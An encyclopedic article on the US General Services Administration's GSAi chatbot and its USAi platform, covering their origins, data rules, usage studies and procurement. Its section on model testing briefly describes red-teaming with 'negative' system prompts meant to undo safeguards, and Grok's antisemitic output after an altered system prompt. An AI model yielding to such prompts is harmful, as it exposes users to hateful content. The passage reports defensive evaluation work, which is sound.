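# GSAi and USAi: the US General Services Administration's generative AI tools for federal employees

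## How the GSA came to build its own chatbot, up to March 2025

GSAi is a chatbot for employees of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the US government. The GSA built it in-house and released it to all its staff in March 2025. Some GSA documents call it "GSA Chat". Five months later, the GSA opened USAi, a platform developed from the same work, to other federal agencies.

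The GSA finds office space for other federal agencies, negotiates contracts they can buy from, and runs technology services for them. In March 2025, it reported over 360 million rentable square feet of property and more than $110 billion in products and services under federal contracts.

GSA's technology arm is the Technology Transformation Services (TTS). A small GSA technology team called 10x set up the test environment that the chatbot grew out of. Another group, 18F, was part of TTS and from 2014 helped agencies across the government build and buy software. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a separate body and, despite its name, not a cabinet department. President Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025 to cut costs and modernise federal technology, and it took over the US Digital Service, a White House technology team. Elon Musk led DOGE for its first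 four months, and it ended in July 2026.

A chatbot has two parts, a model and an interface, which news reports often conflate. The model takes in text and produces more text. Zach Whitman, the GSA's chief AI officer, said on a podcast produced by the GSA (2024) that developers train large language models to emulate the speech and text found on the internet. The interface is the web page with a box to type in, a log-in and a list of past conversations. One interface can pass questions to any of several models, and its owner can swap the models without rebuilding the rest. GSAi is an interface, and in March 2025 it used models from Anthropic and Meta. The GSA's first worry about chatbots was where the typed text goes, and whoever runs the interface has considerable control over that.

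### Early rules and a first pilot

David Shive, the GSA's chief information officer, signed an interim policy on tools like ChatGPT about six months after ChatGPT's public release. Federal News Network obtained a copy and dated it to 9 June 2023. The concern was that employees would leak federal data by typing it into a public chatbot, which would send it to a company whose systems the government had not authorised to hold it. The company might also train later models on that text, and those models could reveal it to strangers.

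The GSA therefore blocked public chatbots from its network and devices. Employees could request an exception by form, either for job-related research or for non-sensitive work with public information. Even with an exception, they could not put internal emails, draft decisions, protected purchasing information or personal data in prompts, and a person had to review any code or publishable text the chatbot produced. Models that the GSA deployed and managed itself were allowed once the agency had assessed and authorised them, and with specific permission they could even handle personal information. So well before DOGE existed, a tool under the agency's own control was the obvious choice for using AI on work that involved internal information.

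The GSA was not unusually strict. The Environmental Protection Agency had blocked ChatGPT a month earlier, while the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, let staff experiment under a list of dos and don'ts. The GSA also meant its rule to be temporary, with an expiry date of 30 June 2024 (Cooper, 2023, *GSA issues interim rule for controlled access to generative AI*).

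Less is known about the pilot that followed. Ten days before the change of administration in January 2025, the GSA wrote on its blog that it had learned from a pilot how employees used the public tools and was now expanding it. The post did not include the number of participants or any results. If the 2023 restrictions still applied, the pilot would have involved only non-sensitive work.

By October 2024 the agency also had a procedure for deciding which uses to allow. Whitman described an executive board that set the overall level of acceptable risk and an AI safety team under it that ruled on individual staff proposals. Lawyers, ethics officials and people from the business lines took part alongside the technologists, because the GSA wanted them to ask whether a tool should do a job as well as whether it could.

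### The 10x AI Sandbox

GSAi grew directly out of a project called the 10x AI Sandbox. The fullest description comes from The Atlantic, whose reporters spoke to current and former GSA employees and saw internal documents. According to BGR's summary of that account, *DOGE Might Replace Some Government Workers With AI*, 10x designed the sandbox as a cost-effective place for federal employees to test AI on their own specific work, not as a general assistant like ChatGPT.

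John Skiles Skinner, an engineer who worked on the sandbox and later lost his job in the cuts, gives a similar but narrower purpose. In *On GSAi*, Skinner (2025) writes that the goal was to let federal software developers try AI tools safely and find out whether they were useful at all. He quotes a colleague who warned, during a demonstration of the tool, against sticking AI into every product. The GSA was giving other agencies similar advice at the time. Its guide to buying generative AI, published in April 2024, recommended testbeds and sandboxes before any large commitment (GSA, 2024).

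The claim that the sandbox was not a chatbot does not fully fit the published code. The instructions in the GSA's *10x-ai-sandbox*, in a copy stored in December 2024, describe a working chat application. A user logs in with an account tied to a gsa.gov email address, opens a new conversation and picks one of four default models from a drop-down list. File names in the instructions suggest that the team had adapted Open WebUI, a free chat program. The sandbox already looked much like what the GSA released in March. Mainly its audience and purpose changed afterwards, as a tool for finding out whether AI was useful became one that the agency urged everyone to use.

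Accounts differ on when work on the chatbot began. A GSA spokesperson told NBC News that it started 18 months before March 2025, which would be about September 2023. Skinner says he worked on it from November 2023 to January 2024. According to BGR's summary, The Atlantic reported that development began in 2024. Wired's sources said only that the chatbot had been in the works for months. These dates probably refer to different stages. The spokesperson may have counted from the first experiments under the 2023 policy. The Atlantic's date may mark when the sandbox became a test programme with users, since Skinner, if he remembers correctly, was already working on it in 2023. Wired's sources may have meant the time spent turning the sandbox into a product. Only internal records could settle this, but every reported start date falls before Trump's inauguration.

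### January to March 2025

Thomas Shedd, who had spent eight years as an engineer at Tesla, became director of TTS in January 2025. He told staff that the agency would follow an "AI-first strategy". According to BGR, he discussed using coding agents (programs that write software with little supervision) across the government, using AI to analyse contracts, and automating the GSA's finance function. In another meeting he said that TTS, which housed the team building the chatbot, might shrink by at least 50 percent within weeks.

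Wired published the first reports of GSAi on 6 February. SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly seeking to develop ‘GSAi’ government chatbot* (2025) summarises Wired's reporting that the GSA had talked to Google about using Gemini, concluded that it did not meet the project's requirements, and decided to build its own tool. In SiliconANGLE's account, Wired's sources did not explain which requirements Gemini had missed. They also said that DOGE planned to use the chatbot to analyse contract and procurement data.

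Shedd described a "centralized place for contracts so we can run analysis on them" and said it had "been in motion before we started". He said the new part was the possibility of building the whole system in-house and very quickly. SiliconANGLE reads the remark as a description of GSAi, but a central store of contracts is different from a chatbot, and Shedd may have been talking about a separate project that the chatbot might one day connect to. The quotation is therefore good evidence that the new leadership wanted speed and contract analysis, but weaker evidence about the chatbot's history.

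Some older controls still applied in these weeks. TTS reportedly approved Cursor, an AI code editor, then withdrew the approval pending a review because Cursor's maker had no plans to seek clearance soon under FedRAMP, the government's security assessment programme for outside software. The GSA turned to Microsoft's GitHub Copilot instead.

About 150 GSA employees received access to the chatbot in a February trial, and in early March the agency extended it to about 1,500, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, which draws on Wired. That was roughly one employee in eight. Users could choose Meta's Llama 3.2 or either of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The default was Claude Haiku 3.5, the smaller of the two Claude models, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*. An internal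 memo suggested using the chatbot to draft emails, prepare talking points, summarise text and write code. One employee told Wired that it was "about as good as an intern" and gave generic answers.

The GSA was making deep cuts during the trials. Current and former employees told NPR that the agency had dismissed more than 1,000 people in February and aimed to cut its public buildings division by 63 percent. Managers had told staff to expect the agency's budget and workforce to fall by half and those who stayed to be closely monitored, according to *Agency Breakdown General Services Administration* (2026), a timeline by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. At the start of March the GSA closed 18F, which had 90 to 100 technology researchers, designers and product managers. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *18f.org*, its former members said that the TTS director had called 18F "the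 gold standard" of civic technology, and that they did exactly the work DOGE claimed to want.

Official figures do not show clearly how many staff the GSA lost. The agency counted 13,113 employees on 30 April 2025, of whom 1,661 had accepted an offer to resign later. That count may include people on administrative leave, as the 18F staff were in March.

### How far GSAi was DOGE's chatbot

DOGE did not make GSAi, although others were quick to call it DOGE's. The Revolving Door Project's entry for 7 March says that DOGE launched "its GSAi chatbot", and Gizmodo ran the headline *DOGE Is Replacing Fired Workers With a Chatbot*. The code page from December 2024, before DOGE existed, shows a chat application with GSA log-ins. Skinner, writing under his own name, says that nobody from the new administration wrote a line of the code. He had reason to be angry with the people who had dismissed him,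 and he is unlikely to have seen every later change. But FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, citing an agency official, also credits TTS and the GSA's IT employees with helping to build the tool, and the GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* traces the later platform to early in-house chatbot prototypes.

According to the reporting, DOGE's role was to speed up the release. That claim rests mostly on unnamed sources in Wired and The Atlantic, but it is plausible, since Shedd spoke openly of building quickly and Skinner also calls the schedule "alarming" and accelerated. A later FedScoop report, *GSA is planning to bring its chatbot to the rest of government*, provides some counter-evidence. It describes a lengthy research and development process before the release, in which the AI safety team evaluated several major vendors. The two accounts can both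 be true if most of the evaluation took place in 2024 and the new leadership shortened what remained.

It is also unclear who counted as DOGE at the GSA. Washington Technology's *Stephen Ehikian says GSA is primed for a ‘build back’ phase* (2025) reports that Ehikian, the agency's acting head, told employees at his first town hall that there was no DOGE team at the GSA. It also reports that DOGE associates were spending nights in a GSA building. Ehikian later said that he was never "formally" part of DOGE but believed in its mission. Much of what the press called DOGE's push may have come from GSA officials who shared its aims.

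### Replacing staff or helping them

Critics saw the chatbot as a substitute for the people who were leaving. They had evidence besides the timing. Shedd had presented automation and a much smaller TTS within the same few weeks, and Washington Technology describes Ehikian as having promoted AI partly as a way to reduce headcount. *Is AI about to replace thousands of government workers?* (Gülen, 2025) treated the release as a new phase in the administration's effort to shrink the civil service, but also traced the project to 10x under President Biden.

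The GSA presented the chatbot as a tool to support its staff. In its launch statement, it said that employees' feedback and worries about the security of commercial chatbots had driven the development. An agency official, also unnamed, told FedScoop that the main goal was a change of culture towards using AI, and that the GSA measured success by adoption, not by hours or workers saved. That does not settle what the agency's leaders hoped for, since a plan to run the GSA with fewer people would also have needed high adoption. Whitman's remarks from October 2024 carry more weight on this question because he made them before the election. He said that AI was not ready to run whole processes without human control, and that its benefit lay in relieving people of routine work.

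GSAi's limits in March 2025 also count against the stronger claims that it would replace workers. It could not accept uploaded documents, the GSA had blocked the models from its internal knowledge bases, and the rules barred staff from entering non-public information, so GSAi could not have taken over contract review. The worry was about later versions. One GSA worker told The Atlantic that the program could conceivably help plan layoffs or search central stores of federal data, and a former employee warned that AI searches for fraud in contracts would flag many innocent cases, with no apparent safeguard.

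Skinner rejected both readings. He thought the administration wanted the dismissed employees' work to stop altogether, and that AI would be used to take people out of decisions on government spending. His evidence was thin, consisting of the dismissals and a demonstration in which Ehikian asked GSAi for a plan to rewrite the federal purchasing rules. Skinner described the answer as generic and unusable.

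The two main readings probably describe different people. The staff who built the sandbox wanted to learn where AI helped, while the managers who arrived in January 2025 wanted a smaller agency and saw AI as one way to achieve that. The distinction may not have mattered much to employees. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE's talk of efficiency and workforce reduction led federal workers who might have welcomed AI tools to see them as a threat to their jobs, and may have given some of them a reason to delay adopting the tools.

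## The GSAi chatbot in use at the GSA, from March 2025

The GSA released GSAi to all its staff on 20 March 2025. In the announcement, the GSA called it an early-stage tool, encouraged staff to test it and send feedback, and said it was working towards offering it to other agencies.

Employees mainly reached the models through the chat window. Programmers could also use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and receive the answer without a person typing. According to *Inside GSA’s AI Transformation* (2025), a write-up of an interview with Zach Whitman sponsored by the technology reseller Carahsoft, GSA developers connected the API to their coding environments and to older software that automates repetitive office tasks. Whitman said the agency had not expected so much demand for it. MeriTalk reported that he also described an administration console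 that could evaluate different models for different purposes.

According to the Carahsoft write-up, the GSA ran a pilot before GSAi in which it spent nearly a year testing public AI tools on non-sensitive tasks. The agency concluded that a well-designed chatbot could help with 70 to 80 percent of common low-value work, such as writing bullet points and first drafts. The write-up does not explain how the agency arrived at that estimate.

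At its full release, GSAi used models from Anthropic and Meta, as it had in the trials (Claude Haiku 3.5 as the default, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 and Llama 3.2). An agency official told FedScoop that the GSA did not want to depend on a single vendor. By the end of July, FedScoop also listed models from OpenAI and Google.

### One request, step by step

In the spring of 2025, an employee who wanted a summary of a public report would log in with a GSA account and open a new chat. GSAi did not yet accept files, so the employee had to paste the report's text into the box and add an instruction such as "summarise this in one page". The employee could pick a model from the list or leave the default.

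GSAi had controls meant to stop people from sharing personal and sensitive information. FedScoop's launch report does not explain how they worked or how often they failed. Users' text then went to what the official called a managed model service. In this kind of service, an outside company runs the models and the customer's software sends requests to them.

The model processed the instruction and the pasted text together and wrote its summary a fragment at a time. It could draw only on that text and its training, because the GSA had blocked the models from accessing its document stores. This hardly matters when summarizing a public report, but if an employee asked how the GSA handles a particular kind of lease, the model could only answer in general terms or guess. This may be why the employee who compared the trial version to an intern found its answers generic, though that was only one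 person's opinion.

The summary then appeared in the chat window, and the GSA logged the prompt. The employee could give the summary a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. The employee was responsible for checking the summary against the report.

### What staff could type in

In the trial memo, the GSA told users not to enter "federal nonpublic information", which included work products, emails and internal conversations, or any personal information. The passage Nolan quotes closely follows the GSA's 2023 policy on chatbots. Engadget reports that the memos also excluded "controlled unclassified information", a government category for material that is sensitive but not classified. The agency seems to have applied its ChatGPT rule to its own tool, although the 2023 policy had allowed GSA-run models to handle personal data with specific permission.

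The rule was odd given that the GSA's launch announcement had presented GSAi as a secure alternative to commercial tools and said it would protect sensitive information. If staff obeyed the rule, GSAi would contain little sensitive information to protect. The agency may have been thinking of mistakes, since an internal email pasted into GSAi by accident does less harm than one pasted into a public chatbot. It may also have wanted to start cautiously. The rule made the tool less useful, and Gizmodo pointed out that it prevented staff from using GSAi even for ordinary jobs like summarising meeting notes.

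The GSA later relaxed the rule, but it is unclear exactly when. The first sign came in July 2025, when Ehikian told a conference that contracting officers were using GSAi to review contracts and that other staff were using it to describe buildings before the GSA put them on the market. FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi* reported the remarks. Such work usually involves internal material, though parts of many federal contracts are public.

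By September, everyday uses included summarising meeting notes, according to *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025). GSA employees were using the chatbot through USAi by then, so the later rules apply to that version. The agency's inventory of AI uses for 2025 still listed "Enterprise Chatbot (GSAi)" separately, and the GSA described it as a general aid for writers, researchers and engineers.

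The formal policy also changed in November 2025, when the GSA (2025) issued a directive requiring ordinary users to "protect federal nonpublic information" and report security incidents. Its list of users' duties omits the 2023 ban on putting such information in prompts. The GSA (2026) replaced that directive in March 2026 to align with newer White House instructions. Neither directive fully specifies what an employee may paste into the chat window, because the agency keeps its detailed guidance on an internal website.

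The clearest evidence is a privacy assessment of the GSA's own USAi chatbot, which the GSA (2026) completed in June. By then, the agency's AI Oversight Committee had approved drafting correspondence and summarising documents as general uses, and the GSA expected both to involve some personal information, such as email addresses. Users could upload files, but the GSA now told them not to submit *unnecessary* sensitive information, and the committee reviewed any use that involved a significant amount of personal data. The GSA had therefore replaced its ban on entering personal information with a requirement to keep it to a minimum, though some types of data remained off limits. The evidence on other internal material is less direct, but it is hard to see how staff could draft the agency's correspondence without entering any.

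The rule on how to use the chatbot's answers changed less. In March 2025, the official told FedScoop that the tool was not meant for official agency decisions. In 2026, the GSA told users to check answers before relying on them in official business, and restricted the chatbot's use for high-stakes decisions without human oversight.

### Chats as federal records

At launch, the GSA logged prompts but did not classify conversations with GSAi as federal records. Agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, which oversees government record-keeping.

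More than a year later, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* set out how the law applies. William Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August. Under the law, a record is information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of its activities or for its value as information. Typing a question into a chatbot does not in itself create a record. Whether the text becomes one depends on what happens to it afterwards, such as whether the agency relies on it for a decision, circulates it, or saves it in an agency system for official use.

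The Archives give two examples. In one, an employee asks a chatbot some preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's subject and never uses or shares the answers. Those chats are probably not records, even though she had switched on the history feature. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* describes such uses as for "personal convenience". In the other example, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform, and one person's log becomes a record when the security department pulls it for an investigation.

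By this test, the GSA's position in March 2025 was right for many chats and too broad for others. A summary that nobody used would not be a record. If an employee pasted the summary into a briefing paper and sent the paper to a manager, it probably would be a record, and the retention rules for briefing papers would apply. The code that GSA staff wrote for GSAi would probably also be a record, because the Archives treat AI-related code written by an agency as a record. Unmodified commercial software does not count.

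The GSA had already changed its practice by the time the guidance came out. According to the June 2026 privacy assessment, it keeps raw prompts and answers for 30 days under a schedule for short-lived records, then deletes or sanitises them. It also keeps redacted copies for analysis and product improvement, with no stated time limit. Only records need a schedule, so the GSA appears to have started treating chats as short-lived records. An employee whose chat shaped a decision would need to save it elsewhere within those 30 days.

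FedScoop's report on the launch mentions fears that DOGE might use AI to surveil federal workers. The GSA says the chatbot is "not deployed as an employee surveillance tool", but administrators can produce reports on how much and how often individual employees use it.

### The first five weeks of use

The best evidence on how staff used GSAi is *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools*, a 2025 study by the GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences with the IT office and two other GSA teams. The evaluators analysed the chatbot's logs from 21 March to 25 April 2025 and ran an online survey, open to all staff from 5 May to 2 June, that drew 281 responses. They also interviewed six of the respondents.

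In those five weeks, 3,959 people used GSAi at least once. That was 35 percent of an estimated 11,452 employees, excluding those who had accepted the offer to resign later. With them included, the share would be 30 percent.

Most of these people did not use GSAi much. The median user sent six prompts in five weeks. Only 16 percent of users gave feedback on an answer, although the GSA had asked for feedback at launch. The GSA had also made a point of offering several models, but 82 percent of users only used the default. If the default had not changed since the trials, it was the smaller of the two Claude models.

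The evaluators sorted people by how often they used GSAi and compared the groups' answers. In the survey, a "barrier" was something that kept a person from using the chatbot more, and a "drawback" was a disadvantage of it.

| Group | Share of GSA staff | Survey respondents | Top barrier | Top drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used GSAi or any other AI tool | 65%, together with the next group | 33 (12%) | Did not think AI was useful for their work | Over-reliance and less critical thinking |
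| Never used GSAi but used another AI tool | See above | 39 (14%) | Used a different tool instead | Unsure |
| Tried GSAi at least once | 24% | 107 (38%) | Output quality | Not integrated with existing work; poor or inaccurate content |
| Used it weekly | 9% | 63 (22%) | Missing features; inaccurate content | Not integrated with existing work |
| Used it at least daily | 2% | 39 (14%) | Missing features | Not integrated with existing work |

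Inaccurate content and poor output quality were the most common barriers overall, at 33 percent each. The most common drawback, at 52 percent, was that GSAi was not integrated into existing workflows. Employees had to copy text from an email or document, paste it into GSAi, and copy the answer back.

Respondents who had used GSAi mostly used it to draft and edit text, summarise and do research. Every group cited efficiency and time savings most often as benefits, including people who used no AI, although 27 percent of those non-users saw no benefits. Over 40 percent of daily users selected all six listed benefits.

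Several groups also wanted to know what they were allowed to use the chatbot for. The GSA evaluators recommended that the agency keep clarifying the permitted uses, give examples for particular jobs, and connect GSAi with the other tools staff used. They thought training would help weekly users most, who were also the most interested in it.

### What the study can show

The log figures are reliable for the period they cover because they count everyone who used the chatbot. The survey is much less reliable, since only about one employee in forty answered it and frequent users were overrepresented. Roughly 230 employees, or two percent of staff, used GSAi daily, and 39 of them responded, about one in six. Of the about 7,500 employees who had never used it, 72 responded, about one in a hundred. These response rates are approximate because the survey began after the log period ended.

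This affects the two main complaints differently. Lack of integration was the leading drawback for all three groups of users but not for either group of non-users, who made up most of the staff, so the figure for the GSA as a whole is probably below 52 percent. Complaints about quality came most clearly from people who had tried GSAi without becoming regular users. This group made up about two thirds of all users but only half of the users who answered the survey, so more than 33 percent of users may have been dissatisfied with GSAi's answers.

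The study did not compare how long tasks took with and without GSAi, or check a sample of the chatbot's answers for errors. It did find that people who used AI more often were more likely to believe that GSAi would improve their productivity. Using AI may have convinced them, or people who already believed in AI may have used it more.

The evaluators call the study a formative evaluation, meaning one intended to improve a product. They note that it had no analysis plan, so they had not committed in advance to particular comparisons. That is reasonable for such a study, but it is another reason to give little weight to small differences between groups of 33 or 39 people.

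The logs also don't show how many employees avoided AI altogether. Some staff also had Gemini or ChatGPT, and the evaluators report that most employees were using GSAi alongside other AI tools. Of the 72 respondents who had never used GSAi, 39 had used another AI tool.

### Officials' figures

Officials soon gave higher figures, which were also claims of success because the GSA judged the chatbot by adoption. The Carahsoft write-up accompanying a broadcast of 11 June 2025 reported "active use" by roughly 30 percent of the workforce but did not define the term. This fits the study if "active" meant having used GSAi at least once. It also matches the study's figure that includes departing staff, though that may be a coincidence.

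In July, Ehikian made a much stronger claim: "Fifty percent, on average, of GSA employees are using this tool every single day." FedScoop said it was unclear how he had arrived at the percentage. It wrote "nearly half" in its headline and again at the end of the month.

Ehikian's figure is hard to reconcile with the logs. An average day's users would include the 2 percent who used GSAi daily and some of the weekly users. Even if each weekly user had used it four days out of five, only about one employee in ten would have used it on a typical working day in the first five weeks. For Ehikian's figure to be right, use would have to have grown about fivefold in three months. Use probably grew somewhat, since the GSA added models and staff had time to get used to the tool, but it seems more likely that he was counting something else, such as everyone who had ever used GSAi or everyone who used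 any AI tool.

Ehikian also said that the GSA had saved over 300,000 hours of work in the first half of 2025. He was answering a question about efficiencies gained from AI, but the figure refers to the agency's back-office automation systems, not to GSAi.

In 2026 the GSA still had no figure for the value of chatbots. Whitman said his team was working on one, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. In February he had said that the agency owed the public some transparency about whether USAi was succeeding, and that it planned to release documentation on how the government was using AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026).

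## USAi from August 2025: how it works and what agencies did with it

At the end of July 2025, Zach Whitman said that the GSA wanted to offer GSAi to other agencies, with an isolated copy for each. He told reporters that every agency he had spoken to was working on the same problems and that "everyone's building the exact same thing," according to FedScoop. He hoped that a shared platform would let agencies drop some of their separate AI contracts. Another federal AI official told FedScoop that the government's council of chief AI officers had discussed the idea, and named security and the protection of each agency's data as possible concerns.

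The outline of the plan had become public in June, when reporters found code for a website called AI.gov that TTS had posted on GitHub. 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump's Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* describes a draft page advertising "three powerful AI tools", including a chatbot and an API for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An analytics feature would show how much a particular government team was using AI. The GSA missed the planned launch date of 4 July and chose a different name, but the parts match USAi's so closely that AI.gov was almost certainly the same project.

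On 22 July, senators wrote to Thomas Shedd, David Shive and DOGE's director, Amy Gleason (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). They were most worried about personal data. DOGE was reportedly building a central database, and the senators feared that removing barriers between agencies would weaken protections. They also asked whether AI.gov would replace employees, whether AI had helped write its code, and whether free trials might leave the GSA dependent on vendors. They wanted answers within six days.

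In the same month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a suite of tools for evaluating AI. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) presents USAi as the agency's quick response to the plan. But the code on GitHub was older than the plan, so the plan probably gave official backing to a project already well under way.

USAi opened on 14 August 2025, free of charge, with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Early demonstrations suggested that the GSA had considered up to six more suppliers, including Amazon, Cohere, Mistral and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*. In its announcement, the GSA called USAi an "evaluation suite", a place to try products before buying them, while Shive called it "infrastructure for America's AI future", which implies something permanent. Officials have continued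 to describe it in both ways.

### Chat, API and console

The chat tool is the part most employees see. It can send one prompt to several models so users can compare the answers, according to GSA's *Chat*. Users can also upload documents and turn on web search. The GSA has published parts of the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's question. The published parts tell the model to move quickly away from polarising topics, to favour no company or political view, and to give only general guidance on law, contracts and procurement.

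The API uses one request format, based on OpenAI's, for every model, so a programmer can often switch from Claude to Gemini by changing the model's name in the request. It can also convert text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, which software can use to find relevant passages in a large collection of documents. An agency can set a weekly spending limit for each person, and requests fail once that person reaches it.

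The API has fewer safeguards than the chat tool. According to GSA's *API Documentation*, a Microsoft filter checks requests to OpenAI and xAI models for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, among other things. GSA adds nothing to the makers' own protections for models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. It expects agencies to write their own system prompts and safeguards.

Managers can use the console to decide who may use which models, track costs, and see which offices use AI and for what kinds of task, as Whitman explained in *Tech Trends 2026* (2025), an article in FedTech, a magazine run by the technology vendor CDW. They can also run standard tests or write their own. Whitman wrote in his AI strategy for the GSA that agencies can compare models' answers side by side and export the results for audits.

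The GSA accesses the models through three commercial cloud services, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex. It has contracts with all three, and Whitman pointed out that many agencies do not. An agency with only one cloud supplier has access to fewer models. Early on, the GSA featured Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. By November 2026, its documentation listed 27 models from five companies, including ten from Anthropic and ten from OpenAI, although the selection varied by agency.

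Each agency has its own tenant, an environment separate from other agencies'. Under the GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the GSA does not own or manage an agency's prompts and answers. The agency's administrators can read the logs for a limited period before the system deletes them. Whitman told Nextgov/FCW that the GSA uses data on which agencies use the tools, how many users they have and what they use them for. This partly addresses the senators' worry about pooled data, though it depends on the GSA keeping the tenants apart.

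The policy also states that the vendors of the models have no access to prompts, answers or uploaded documents. The GSA's (2026) privacy assessment for its own tenant, however, lists "AI Service Providers" among the recipients of prompts and responses, for processing only, with a contractual ban on training models with government data. The two statements are compatible if the "providers" are the cloud companies that run the models and the "vendors" are the developers. Google is both, so for Gemini the protection must depend on contracts and on separation inside Google.

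### One agency's trial

The best-documented user outside the GSA is the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), a small regulator that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2026) covers the agency's trial of USAi.

According to the GSA, an agency's trial began with calls and demonstrations. The agency then signed a memorandum of understanding, and the GSA set up the agency's environment. FHFA connected its own sign-on system so employees could log in with their usual credentials. The GSA tells visitors on other networks that USAi opens only from an approved network inside a participating agency.

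FHFA planned to test the models on three jobs:

- analysing public comments on proposed rules, most of which FHFA publishes anyway
- checking the quality of engineers' reports on the condition of residential properties
- working through case files on people and companies suspected of misconduct in mortgage deals, including summarising the evidence and helping to draft suspension orders

The case files are far more sensitive than anything the GSA allowed its own staff to type into GSAi in March 2025. FHFA said it would not upload Social Security numbers from the case files or the engineers' reports, and limited access to people who needed the material for their work. It gave users no privacy training specific to USAi.

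Staff on a trial could compare models on their own work, while managers used the console to estimate what a full purchase would cost. AI companies charge per user or per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Whitman told FedTech that there is a "crossover point" between the two. If a licence cost a hypothetical $20 a month, paying per token would be cheaper for an agency whose average employee used $5 worth of tokens, but licences would be cheaper if average use rose above $20. In May 2026, Whitman said that the gap between heavy and light users was wide and that agencies should pay for what they consumed, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026).

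After testing a model, an agency could buy it through the normal federal marketplace or stay on USAi. The GSA was to delete FHFA's accounts, logs and data within 30 days of the end of the agreement, and by July 2026 at the latest. FHFA would keep the documents it had produced on its own network. FHFA wrote its assessment before that deadline, so the assessment is evidence of what the agency wanted to do with the models but not of how well they performed.

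### Why use USAi when ChatGPT was almost free?

In August 2025, agencies could also get chatbots directly from the companies for very little. Under OneGov, the GSA negotiates discounts for the whole government as if it were one large customer. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that month to supply their software for nominal fees. Google's offer of Gemini was still on the GSA's price list in November 2026, at 47 cents per agency. (The list is now called GSA's *Buy SI*, because the GSA has started to write "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".)

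An agency that buys a chatbot also needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval for federal IT systems, which can take months. An agency comparing three companies' products might have to repeat much of this work for each. Ryan Palmer, the GSA's architecture lead for AI, made this argument in October 2026, when agencies had to pay for USAi. He said the GSA was handling "most of the boring work", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026).

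A OneGov deal also covered one company's product, whereas USAi let an agency switch between companies' models and see detailed data on how its staff used them. Whitman presented both schemes as answers to managers' reluctance to buy everyone a licence just to try a chatbot. In principle an agency could test models on USAi and then buy the best one through OneGov. The agency would then be less likely to get stuck with a product it had chosen only because the first year was almost free.

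Agencies that use USAi still have to do some of the work themselves. GSA warns in its documentation that API access alone does not permit an agency to deploy an application, and that agencies need the required authority to operate before releasing one to users. FHFA still had to assess the privacy risks. Palmer's argument is therefore stronger for an agency that only wants the chat tool than for one that wants to build AI into its own systems.

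Whitman acknowledged other drawbacks in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), a report on a talk he gave days after the launch. Agencies do not fully control a shared service or choose its models, and the GSA may not prioritize unusual needs. He also said that the GSA did not want to be in this business long term, because the market would eventually solve the problem. The GSA later moved away from that position. In February 2026 Whitman suggested that the official launch might come in 2027, and by October Palmer was describing a move from small pilots to "operational use".

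### How the GSA tests models

Whitman described the approval process in the summer of 2025, in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Staff test a "family" of related models, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4. They measure how well the models perform, including whether they match what their makers have told agencies, and how readily they produce harmful material such as hate speech. The work includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The GSA's AI safety team then uses the results to decide whether the family meets the agency's standards.

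The testers run the model without a system prompt to see its default behaviour, with a normal one to see how it would behave in a product, and with what Whitman called a "negative" prompt to see how easily instructions can undo its safeguards. The negative prompt presumably pushes the model towards bad behaviour.

The method is useful because a test with only the normal system prompt could miss weaknesses that appear when the prompt changes. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts after someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. This kind of weakness is especially relevant to USAi's API because agencies using it write their own system prompts.

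A GSA-affiliated programmer posted code for a red-teaming program called ViolentUTF, along with a guide that covers toxic language and misinformation. The code refers to GSAi. The GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it used other red-teaming platforms or tested for misinformation. Whitman's September 2025 strategy mentioned plans for joint tests with other federal bodies, and the GSA later announced a partnership with the standards institute NIST on evaluation methods.

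The GSA does not appear to have published its pass marks or any named model's scores. Participating agencies can see more, since the GSA's *Console* promises access to the USAi team's tests and benchmarks, and the GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* tells users to consult benchmarks when choosing a model. Outsiders cannot check why the GSA accepted one model and held back another, which mattered in its later decisions on Grok and Claude.

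Approving models by family saves time when companies release new versions every few weeks. But two models with similar names can behave differently, and the GSA has not explained how much testing a new member of an approved family receives. Agencies can rerun the tests themselves to check whether a model has got worse, but in May 2026 the GSA had no general advice on how often to do so. Whitman told FedScoop that guidance given without knowing what an agency used the model for would be "kind of a platitude".

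The GSA also ranks models by users' ratings of their answers. Shive said the rankings could show which model was best for questions about particular subjects, such as purchasing or buildings. The ratings may not be very representative, because few users in the GSA's study of its own staff gave feedback and most kept to the default model.

### What the GSA reports about use

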